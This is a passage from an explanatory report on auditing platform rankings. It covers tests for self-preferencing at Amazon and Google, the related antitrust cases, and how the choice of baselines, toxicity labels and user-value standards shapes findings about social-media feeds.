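| Rival A | 4.5 | 80 | 80 | 6th | 24 |
| Rival B | 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 3rd, in another search | 50 |

The own-brand product has the same price and rating as rival A but ranks three places higher, so the matched-features test suggests favouritism. Yet it sells 20 per cent more than rival B from the same position, so the equal-rank test suggests the shop has placed it too low. The equal-rank test is right, because the shop has marked its own product down from 120 to 100. The matched-features test fails because the product has some attraction that the shop knows about and the auditor can't see, such as a low return rate.

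The tests have disagreed on real data too. Spotify ranks new songs in its New Music Friday playlists, and the major record labels owned stakes in the company. In playlists from 2017, major-label songs appeared 1.2 places higher than their visible features predicted. But people streamed them over 40 per cent more than other songs in the same position, which suggests Spotify ranked them too low.

In simulations where Reimers and Waldfogel knew the true bias, the equal-rank test gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time and the matched-features test 78 per cent. When there was no bias, the matched-features test was right only 13 per cent of the time. These rates depend on the set-up, in which the own-brand products often differed from rivals in ways the auditor couldn't see. Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, also favours tests based on outcomes,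 provided researchers can estimate what would have happened under other rankings.

The equal-rank test requires sales figures, which platforms seldom share, and it assumes that a good position helps the platform's own products and its rivals' equally. If loyal customers scroll down to find Amazon Basics, its products could sell well from a low position even when Amazon is favouring them. The top slot is a particular problem because the product there may have beaten the runner-up narrowly or by a wide margin.

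### What studies of Amazon have found

Reimers and Waldfogel applied both tests to Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal page, which lists about 50 discounted ebooks. Amazon's own titles appeared about five places higher than their visible features predicted. They also sold half as many copies as other publishers' books in the same position, so both tests indicated self-preferencing.

A fuller model estimated how much weight the ranking gave to price, appeal and Amazon's ownership. The estimated weights were 12.74 for ownership and 19.26 for each unit of appeal, which is measured on a logarithmic scale. Ownership therefore counted as much as 0.66 units of appeal (12.74 / 19.26). Since e^0.66 is about 1.9, Amazon ranked its own books as if they were nearly twice as popular as they were. The model estimated that the average position of Amazon's titles was 17.5 with this preference and would have been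 41.1 without it.

Apart from this preference, Amazon's ranking seemed to favour benefit to shoppers over sales revenue. Without the preference, it would have achieved 98.9 per cent of the greatest benefit to shoppers that any order could provide, but only 90.2 per cent of the greatest possible revenue. An outside company estimated the sales figures from bestseller ranks, and the estimates may be less accurate for Amazon's titles, nearly all of which subscribers could borrow. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the results more as an illustration of their method than as a measurement of Amazon.

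For ordinary searches, most researchers have had to compare items with similar features. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 frequent US shoppers in 2022. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. After the researchers adjusted for price, reviews, delivery, availability and relevance, the advantage was 3.8 places, compared with 6.6 for a paid listing. Well-known outside brands, such as Duracell, had no significant advantage, so name recognition alone probably doesn't explain the result. But Amazon could also have ranked products using click and purchase rates, which the researchers could not see.

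Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found a much larger advantage: 24 places. The study covered 8.2 million listings from 100 common searches on 22 national Amazon sites. However, it adjusted for fewer features, so more of the gap could reflect real differences between products.

A change during the study is more persuasive than the size of the gap. In September 2023 the European Union named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which bars gatekeepers from favouring their own products in rankings. About two months later, the advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from about 30 places to 20, while other major brands kept their positions. Shoppers are unlikely to have lost interest in these brands that quickly. The advantage also fell outside the EU, and US regulators had sued Amazon that September too, so it's unclear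 which pressure mattered more.

Most of the fall came from changes to the set of Amazon products that appeared in the results. When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, the product dropped by only about two places. Amazon may have changed how it selected products for the results rather than how it scored them. It was also discontinuing many of its own brands in 2023, which could explain part of the change.

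In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used over a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites to measure how visible each product was across the whole site, excluding paid results. In one study, they followed products whose default seller switched between Amazon and another company. Only one of eight samples showed significantly higher visibility when Amazon was the default seller, and the difference was 4.9 per cent. In the other study, Amazon Basics products were 46 to 50 per cent less visible than close substitutes.

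The choice of adjustments may explain some of the disagreement. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for sales ranks in their study of default sellers. A product that Amazon favours sells more, so adjusting for its sales can hide some of the favouritism. Without that adjustment, though, real popularity can look like favouritism.

Amazon can also promote its brands through advertising. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) found that Amazon's own batteries received an average of 520 recommendations in sponsored slots and 46 in unpaid ones. Outside companies pay Amazon for sponsored slots, but when Amazon's own brand takes one, any payment stays within the company, and Amazon gives up what another advertiser would have paid. A study of unpaid results alone would miss this kind of promotion.

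### The allegations against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023 for illegally maintaining a monopoly. They alleged that Amazon biased search results towards its own products "over ones that Amazon knows are of better quality". They also alleged that Amazon filled the results with irrelevant advertisements, which staff called "defects", and that its founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of these advertisements. If the FTC proves this, it will show that managers knowingly gave up relevance for advertising revenue.

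The complaint presents these practices mainly as things a monopolist can get away with. Its central charges concern Amazon's delivery service and its rules on discounts. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified an offer from the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button, if Amazon finds a lower price on another site. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust. The rule could protect shoppers from overpriced offers, discourage sellers from charging less elsewhere, or do both.

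In a March 2024 report to the EU, which Waldfogel quotes, Amazon stated that its ranking models do not distinguish between its own products and other companies'. This could be true even if Amazon's products have an advantage, because a model that rewards profit or fast delivery could favour them without identifying who made them.

The FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit on 31 August 2026. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports their allegation that Amazon secretly manipulated how it set ad prices, overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion. In November they also alleged that Amazon had raised some ad prices by as much as 250 per cent, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*.

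Amazon (2026) replied that the average inflation-adjusted price per click on its main search ads stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, and that the ads became better at producing sales. Flat prices don't refute the charge, because prices might have fallen without the alleged manipulation. Even if the FTC wins, the case will mainly show how Amazon charged for ads, not how it ordered the unpaid results.

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether any of these allegations were true. Rhodes reports that a judge in Seattle is due to hear the 2023 case, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. The date could still change, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone the trial because a related one in California is running late. Since the main charges concern prices and delivery, the judge may not need to decide whether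 Amazon biased its search results.

### What the US case revealed about Google's ranking

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US Justice Department's case against Google that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. Google appealed. The trial brought out a lot of evidence about how Google ranks pages, although the ruling was not about biased rankings.

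Google pays people to rate search results according to written guidelines. It combines their ratings into a quality score, which it uses to judge proposed changes to the ranking, and trains some of its models on the ratings. Clicks also feed into the scoring of pages, through a system called Navboost that uses 13 months of records of which results people clicked for each query.

A search engine can use clicks as evidence without trying to maximise them. Google documentation that leaked in 2024 lists separate counts for "good" clicks, "bad" clicks and the last and longest click in a search, which suggests that engineers wanted to know whether people had found what they were looking for. Like TikTok's leaked formula, the documentation leaves out the weights.

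Mehta also found that a 2020 Google study showed the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company with strong competitors would expect to lose customers.

The study shows that Google had little revenue incentive to maintain the quality of its results, but it doesn't show that Google made them worse to earn more. The same ruling describes Google's search engine as the best in the industry. As with Facebook's launch decisions, what managers did next would be better evidence, particularly whether they kept paying for improvements they expected to add nothing to revenue.

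Emails from 2019 show how a business target could conflict with quality. Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, was worried about pressure to increase the number of searches. He pointed out that Google could easily increase searches in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction, which would make people search again. The emails aren't evidence that Google turned anything off.

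### The European shopping case

The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in its search results. Such services show prices for a product from many shops. The Commission found that Google displayed its own service prominently at or near the top of its results, while even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024.

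The Commission compared the rules that Google applied to its own service and to rivals. Google's general ranking software could demote rival services, but Google's own service was exempt. Unlike the matched-features and equal-rank tests, this comparison does not require estimating how good each service is. Such a difference in rules is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but finding it usually requires access to the company's documents or engineers.

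The Commission also found that rivals' traffic fell suddenly after demotions, by 85 per cent for some sites in Britain and up to 92 per cent in Germany, and said other factors could not explain the falls. These figures show how much position mattered to the rivals, but not whether the demotions were deserved.

The Commission did not object to demotions themselves. Google had designed some of them to push down sites with little original content, and a price-comparison site may consist mostly of information copied from shops. The demotion rule could therefore have been a sincere attempt to improve quality, but Google exempted its own service from it, which suggests a commercial motive.

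### Why favouritism may not harm buyers

Even clear favouritism doesn't prove that buyers are worse off. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) tested what Amazon's brands are worth to shoppers in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*. They asked 1,579 people to choose products from categories such as batteries and socks, and used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from a randomly chosen group. This group chose products with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews, and didn't spend more time searching.

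The researchers then used these choices to estimate consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from a purchase beyond what they pay. Removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4 per cent, or about 17 cents per search. Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher in the unpaid results than their visible features predicted, and about five places higher when the model also allowed for hidden appeal. Yet moving them down six places would lower consumer surplus by 0.3 per cent, or about one cent per search.

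Farronato and colleagues explain this by differences in taste. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers would get $1 more value from Amazon's product, while 40 would get $2 more from a rival's. The rival's product has the higher average appeal, because its advantage totals $80, compared with $60 for Amazon's. If finding the second product on the page takes effort worth 50 cents, everyone will still look for the one they prefer. Putting the rival's product first therefore takes $30 worth of effort from the 60 shoppers, while putting Amazon's first takes only $20 worth from the other 40. Shoppers as a group are better off with Amazon's product first, even though a ranking by average appeal would put it second.

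This is good evidence that self-preferencing and harm to shoppers are separate questions, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon's ranking is harmless. The losses from demotion are estimates from a model that assumes a figure for shoppers' sensitivity to price, because the experiment couldn't measure it. The participants were frequent Amazon shoppers using computers. One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team finished the research.

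The most important limit of these estimates is that they cover only the short run. If rivals expect Amazon to rank its own version above theirs, they may stop developing new products or leave the site. Shoppers would then have fewer choices, a loss that an experiment lasting a few weeks could not detect. Favouritism could also push rivals to improve. Katz (2024) shows in *Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits* that self-preferencing can strengthen or weaken competition depending on the circumstances, and argues that authorities have to examine its actual effects in each case.

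US and European authorities have also differed over what a complainant must prove. In the American search case, a group of states argued that Google had harmed competition by making specialised rivals, such as travel and local-review sites, less visible. Judge Mehta dismissed this claim in 2023, before the trial, without finding that Google had treated those rivals equally. He dismissed it because the states had not produced evidence that Google's conduct harmed competition in the markets they had defined.

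## Where judgements of value enter the measurement

The Amazon studies measured favouritism and harm to shoppers separately, but findings about social feeds often mix fact and judgement. A finding that "the algorithm amplifies toxic content" depends on what the investigators chose to compare the feed with and what they counted as toxic. Two investigators who make these choices differently can report opposite results about the same feed.

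### One feed, three comparisons

Suppose 30 per cent of the posts in a ranked feed are hostile. An investigator also has three other figures, all invented for this example, for the same users on the same day, and applies the usual amplification formula.

| Baseline | Hostile posts in the baseline | Amplification | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20% | +50% | What changes when a user switches to the ranked feed? |
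| Candidate pool | 35% | −14% | Do the scoring and later adjustments favour hostile posts over the others available? |
| Feed ranked by stated preferences | 15% | +100% | How far is the feed from what users say they want? |

All three results are correct, so one newspaper could report that the algorithm increases hostility by half and another that it cuts hostility by a seventh.

The pool is more hostile than the chronological feed, so the extra hostility enters when the platform fetches posts, perhaps because it adds posts by strangers. The later steps remove some of it. An engineer who saw only the first row of figures might change the scoring formula, although the larger problem is in the fetching.

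The choice of unit also affects how large a change looks. If the share of hostile posts rises from 20 to 30 per cent, that can be reported as 50 per cent more hostile posts or as 12.5 per cent fewer posts that aren't hostile. For something rare, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is an amplification of 100 per cent, although most users would never notice it. Reporting both shares lets readers judge the size of the change.

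None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often. The platform selects the pool itself, so a company that filled it with hostile posts would make its scoring formula look good. Stated preferences depend on the question asked.

Even a random order can mislead as a baseline. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommendations with each user's own history, counting items with warnings for content such as blood and gore. In one dataset a list of the most popular items amplified these warnings most, and in another a random list did. Personalised recommenders amplified them least. Someone who treated random selection as neutral would conclude that personalisation protects people from gore, when it may just be following their tastes. The history baseline is also biased, because a person who has watched many violent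 films can receive many more without any measured amplification.

The investigator has to choose a baseline that suits the question, preferably before seeing the results, and name it in the same sentence as the finding. Morosini and colleagues name their baseline when they report that X amplifies toxic and right-leaning posts "relative to the chronological feed". Other people can easily leave out that phrase when they repeat the result.

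### Labels that need an argument

Toxicity, quality and misinformation are what social scientists call constructs, ideas that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to choose a procedure to stand in for the idea, such as a software score or a rating of the website. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) introduced this way of thinking to computer science. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that the procedure captures the idea.

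*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, summarises the tests that Jacobs and Wallach proposed. Four of them are easy to apply to a "toxic" label:

| Test | What it asks | Example for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the procedure cover all the relevant parts of the idea? | Does it catch polite contempt as well as swearing? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the idea? | Do human readers give similar ratings? |
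| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Do scores rise for any post about politics? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what should follow? | Do people leave discussions after high-scoring comments? |

Many researchers have measured toxicity with Perspective API, a service that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) quotes its definition of toxic language: "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comments likely to drive someone away from a discussion". Researchers can test whether people leave, but whether a comment is unreasonable is partly a judgement of value, and supporters and opponents of a policy may judge the same comment differently.

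*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) argues that the service did not match its own definition. The service scored each text without its context, so an insult between friends got the same score as one between enemies. The training labels differed from the definition given to users, and the service's makers retrained the model without announcing it. The score doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it, but the study of debunking posts takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

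Perspective API, which scores posts for toxicity, will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody will be able to score new posts with it after that. Researchers who kept their posts and some human labels can test a replacement on them. Those who kept only the scores won't know whether a later rise in measured toxicity comes from the platform or from the new scorer.

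"Quality" has similar problems. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) treated a source as trustworthy if NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scored it at least 60 out of 100. CNN and Fox News passed, while Breitbart and Daily Kos did not. The study also classed posts as misinformation by their source, so a careful article on a low-rated site counts as untrustworthy and a careless one on a high-rated site counts as trustworthy. These errors may matter more here than in an average over a million posts, because the study used eight posts at a time in its survey and 15 in its interviews.

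Agreement between labellers supports a label only if they could have disagreed. Two language models may give the same label because they picked up the same bias in training, so agreement among people with different politics is better evidence.

### Four errors

#### Inferring an aim from a bad outcome

Kim and colleagues showed participants a feed that sorted Facebook posts only by how much engagement they had received. One participant said "it's trying to generate controversy to drive up engagement". The participant was right about engagement, but the sorting rule had no term for controversy. Divisive posts were at the top because people had reacted to them.

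Researchers can make the same mistake in their choice of words. Morosini and colleagues write that left-leaning content was "actively suppressed" for right-leaning users. They had found only that such posts were less common in the For You feed than in the Following feed, which could happen without any rule about politics.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can see only what they do. In their model, the platform can still make users worse off because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences.

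#### Taking the announced aim for the actual one

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues described Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric as a proxy for well-being, the company's announced aim. The Facebook Papers later showed that the company was also worried about declining activity.

Company statements are still useful for deciding where to look. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined a 2025 update to X's older repository, using the company's posts and help pages to choose which parts to inspect. They then checked every claim against the code. Because the repository has about 615,000 lines, they started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back to whatever produced it.

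When Twitter first released the code in 2023, it said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The repository also contained old code that the new pipeline never used. These gaps show that the promise was too strong. The company may still have meant it, since a bad outcome alone doesn't establish what the company intended.

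#### Treating engagement as proof of benefit

YouTube's engineers used watch time as one sign of long-term satisfaction. If a study measures satisfaction only by watch time, people who watch more are more satisfied by definition, so the study can't test whether they really are.

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) use a model to show how far engagement and benefit to users can diverge. A platform offers each user two items at a time. Most users prefer popular items, but a small minority would get much more from niche ones. Engagement measures whether a user picks anything, not how much they enjoy it. A platform that maximises engagement shows only popular items, so it never learns which users would love the niche ones.

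Under an alternative policy, the platform offers one item of each kind and drops the niche items for users who don't choose them. If the platform gives nearly as much weight to future visits as to the present one, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises the average value to users by 53.4 per cent.

The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1 per cent of users like niche items, such an item is worth 99 units to them in the model, compared with 1 unit for a popular item. Averaging across users also assumes that large gains for a few people can make up for small losses to many, which is a judgement of value. The model shows that engagement can be a poor guide to benefit, but not how poor it is on any real platform.

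#### Passing from "it maximises engagement" to "it is wrong"

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) write in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that engagement ranking emphasises "short-term individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty". In the next sentence they refer to the "detrimental effects" of feed algorithms, citing studies of those effects. But a feed that emphasises enjoyment is bad only if enjoyment ought to count for less than something else, and people who open an app for ten minutes of fun may disagree that it should.

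The tool they built handles this better because users set the weights on 19 values, and so supply the value judgement themselves. In 188 feeds re-ranked this way, the new order had almost no relation to the platform's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Only someone who also believes that a feed should follow the values its user selects can take this as evidence that the platform's ranking was wrong.

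### What users value as a standard

Investigators can try to avoid imposing their own values by asking whether a feed gives users what those users value. But the investigators still have to decide what counts as evidence of that, which could be what users do, what they reject or what they say.

#### Behaviour when preferences conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host takes it away. Their model gives each user a reflective side, which decides whether to visit, and an impulsive side, which can prolong the visit.

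After each item, the reflective side still wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side continues with probability p after each item. A wanted item is worth v, and the time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere. On average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the rest. Take v = 2 and W = 1, with invented values for q and p:

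| | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More posts worth seeing | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More posts that are hard to resist | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes make sessions 60 per cent longer, so an A/B test of session length can't distinguish them. Retention might not reveal the problem either, because in the third row a visit is still better for the user than no visit, so the user keeps coming back. If p rises above five-sixths, the visit's value becomes negative and the user quits. Sessions are longest just before that point, where the visit's net value to the user is zero.

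The case for using behaviour as the standard is that platforms have a lot of data on it and it reflects real choices. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very hard to resist and all of it is about equally worthwhile. A platform could check this by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the third row, users wanted five items and saw eight. Minimising regret would be a bad target, though, because people who never visit have nothing to regret.

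The model counts only the reflective side's preferences as the user's "actual" ones. The researchers chose this definition rather than discovering it. It is reasonable for someone who wants to quit a habit, but less so for someone who enjoys an idle evening and later feels they ought to have read a book.

#### "See less often" as an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) looked for one action with a clear meaning, which they called an anchor, to help them interpret all the others. They studied three days of data on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets and chose clicks on "See less often" as the anchor, because they assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

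A simplified version of the calculation shows how an anchor works:

share of opened notifications that were unwanted = share that got "See less often" / chance that a user rejects an unwanted one

Suppose users reject 3 per cent of the notifications they open. If they reject one in ten of the unwanted ones, 30 per cent are unwanted. If they reject one in 20, 60 per cent are unwanted. Twitter can count the rejections but not the unwanted notifications people put up with.

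Milli and colleagues compared Twitter notifications sent at random with ones chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of those the algorithm chose. Their estimates of value therefore depend on a prior belief about how well the algorithm worked.

| What the user did | Estimated chance that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
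| Watched the video | 77% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

An explicit rejection has a clearer meaning than a like, which people also use to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. But someone who clicks "See less often" may still value football notifications and just want one a week instead of five. The figure for replies also looks high, given that X's former head of product admitted that angry replies were bringing people more ragebait. But people may reply more warmly to tweets they open from a notification than to strangers in their feed, so the figure and the admission could both be right.

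Milli and colleagues tested their measure by checking whether its results made sense, not whether it raised engagement, because they had designed it to differ from engagement. They expected every action except opting out of notifications to raise the estimated value above the starting point of 50 per cent. An earlier version failed this check, putting a click at only 32 per cent, because it did not account for people often opening a notification before deciding to reject it. The correction is sensible, but the check assumes that engagement is a sign of value. Surveys would provide a more independent test, as Milli and colleagues suggest.

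#### What people say they want

Kim and colleagues asked Americans aged 18 to 24 to react instinctively to eight posts in one minute. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They reacted to low-quality and high-quality sources about equally, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones.

Twenty interviewees each arranged posts into a feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orders did. The feeds were also about as politically mixed as that ranking, which is some evidence against the fear that people given a choice will see only their own side.

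An advantage of this standard is that people have time to think before they answer, but they may give answers that sound good. The researchers tried to reduce this by having participants design a feed for someone else, but people may want a more educational feed for a stranger than for themselves. Two participants wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with something like the engagement ranking.

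The study is better evidence about how people explain the gap between stated and revealed preferences than about how common that gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who showed no gap and the one-minute limit encouraged impulsive reactions. They acknowledge that people's true preferences may be impossible to establish.

An investigator hardly needs to choose between the three standards if a feed does badly by all of them. But if people use a feature for hours, never reject it and say they want less of it, the verdict depends on which evidence the investigator gives the most weight, and they have to defend that choice.

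### Whether any audit can be free of values

A critic could object that audits cannot separate facts from values, because every audit begins with a choice of what to measure. Someone who counts hostile posts has already decided that hostility matters. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue similarly that platforms' supposedly "value-free" goal of engagement still favours some values over others.

Investigators' values influence which questions they ask, but don't have to determine the answers. A person who enjoys political fights and a person who hates them can apply the same definition to the same posts and both find that 30 per cent of them fit. If the answer changes with the investigator's politics, the label or the method is faulty, and others can look for the fault.

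Values also affect how much evidence to demand. A regulator worried about an election may act on a result that has a one in ten chance of being a false alarm, while a court considering a large fine may want much stronger proof. An investigator can report the estimate and its margin of error, and leave the threshold to whoever has to act.

The objection is strongest against a whole field of research. Morosini and colleagues chose outcomes that auditors commonly study, such as toxicity and the balance between left and right. If nearly everyone does this, each finding may be accurate, but together they give a lopsided picture. We would know a lot about how feeds treat partisans, but little about whether they help people find work or learn to cook. Correcting this requires researchers with different concerns to measure different outcomes, not just greater care within each study.

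### Legal audits and their lists of harms

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act start from the risks that the Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce, rather than from an open question about what a ranking maximises. As Bekavac and Mayer summarise them, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and minors. The Act names the design of recommender systems as a factor in these risks.

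This has the advantage of making the value premise public. Legislators have already decided that these outcomes are bad, so the auditor can concentrate on whether the ranking contributes to them. Meßmer and Degeling propose four steps: study the platform and the people it affects, turn the risks into specific scenarios, choose measurements, and report the results with recommendations.

One risk can produce many scenarios, so the auditor still has to judge which to test first. Meßmer and Degeling want representatives of the affected groups to take part in the process. They also warn of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to make its practices look legitimate. If a platform could choose the scenarios, it could test only those it expected to pass and mislead the public with accurate findings.

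A list of harms also leaves out benefits. A feed could avoid every harm on the list and still be useless to its readers. Stray and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without defining the good, because software needs an objective. For example, a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which true stories a news recommender should show.

A legal audit also does not necessarily identify the current objective, because a platform that maximises revenue and one that maximises satisfaction could both pass or both fail.

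### Putting finding, standard and verdict on separate lines

An investigator can make the role of values visible by writing the conclusion in three parts. For the invented feed, a report might read:

- Finding: On 3 March, hostile posts made up 30 per cent of the ranked feeds of 800 volunteers. The share was 20 per cent in their chronological feeds, 35 per cent in their candidate pools and 15 per cent in feeds ranked by their survey answers. Three people labelled each post, and the majority decided.
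- Standard: A feed should not contain more hostile posts than it would if it followed its users' stated preferences.
- Verdict: The feed fails this standard, because it contains twice as many.

Another investigator might hold that a platform need only avoid favouring hostile posts over the others available. The first line would stay the same, but the feed would meet this standard because hostile posts are less common in it than in the pool. Anyone disputing the labels would have to challenge the first line. The objection that people should see more conflict than they ask for would apply to the second.

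A claim about what the company wanted belongs in the finding and needs its own evidence, such as a launch record. If the investigators can't agree on a standard, they can publish the finding without a verdict.
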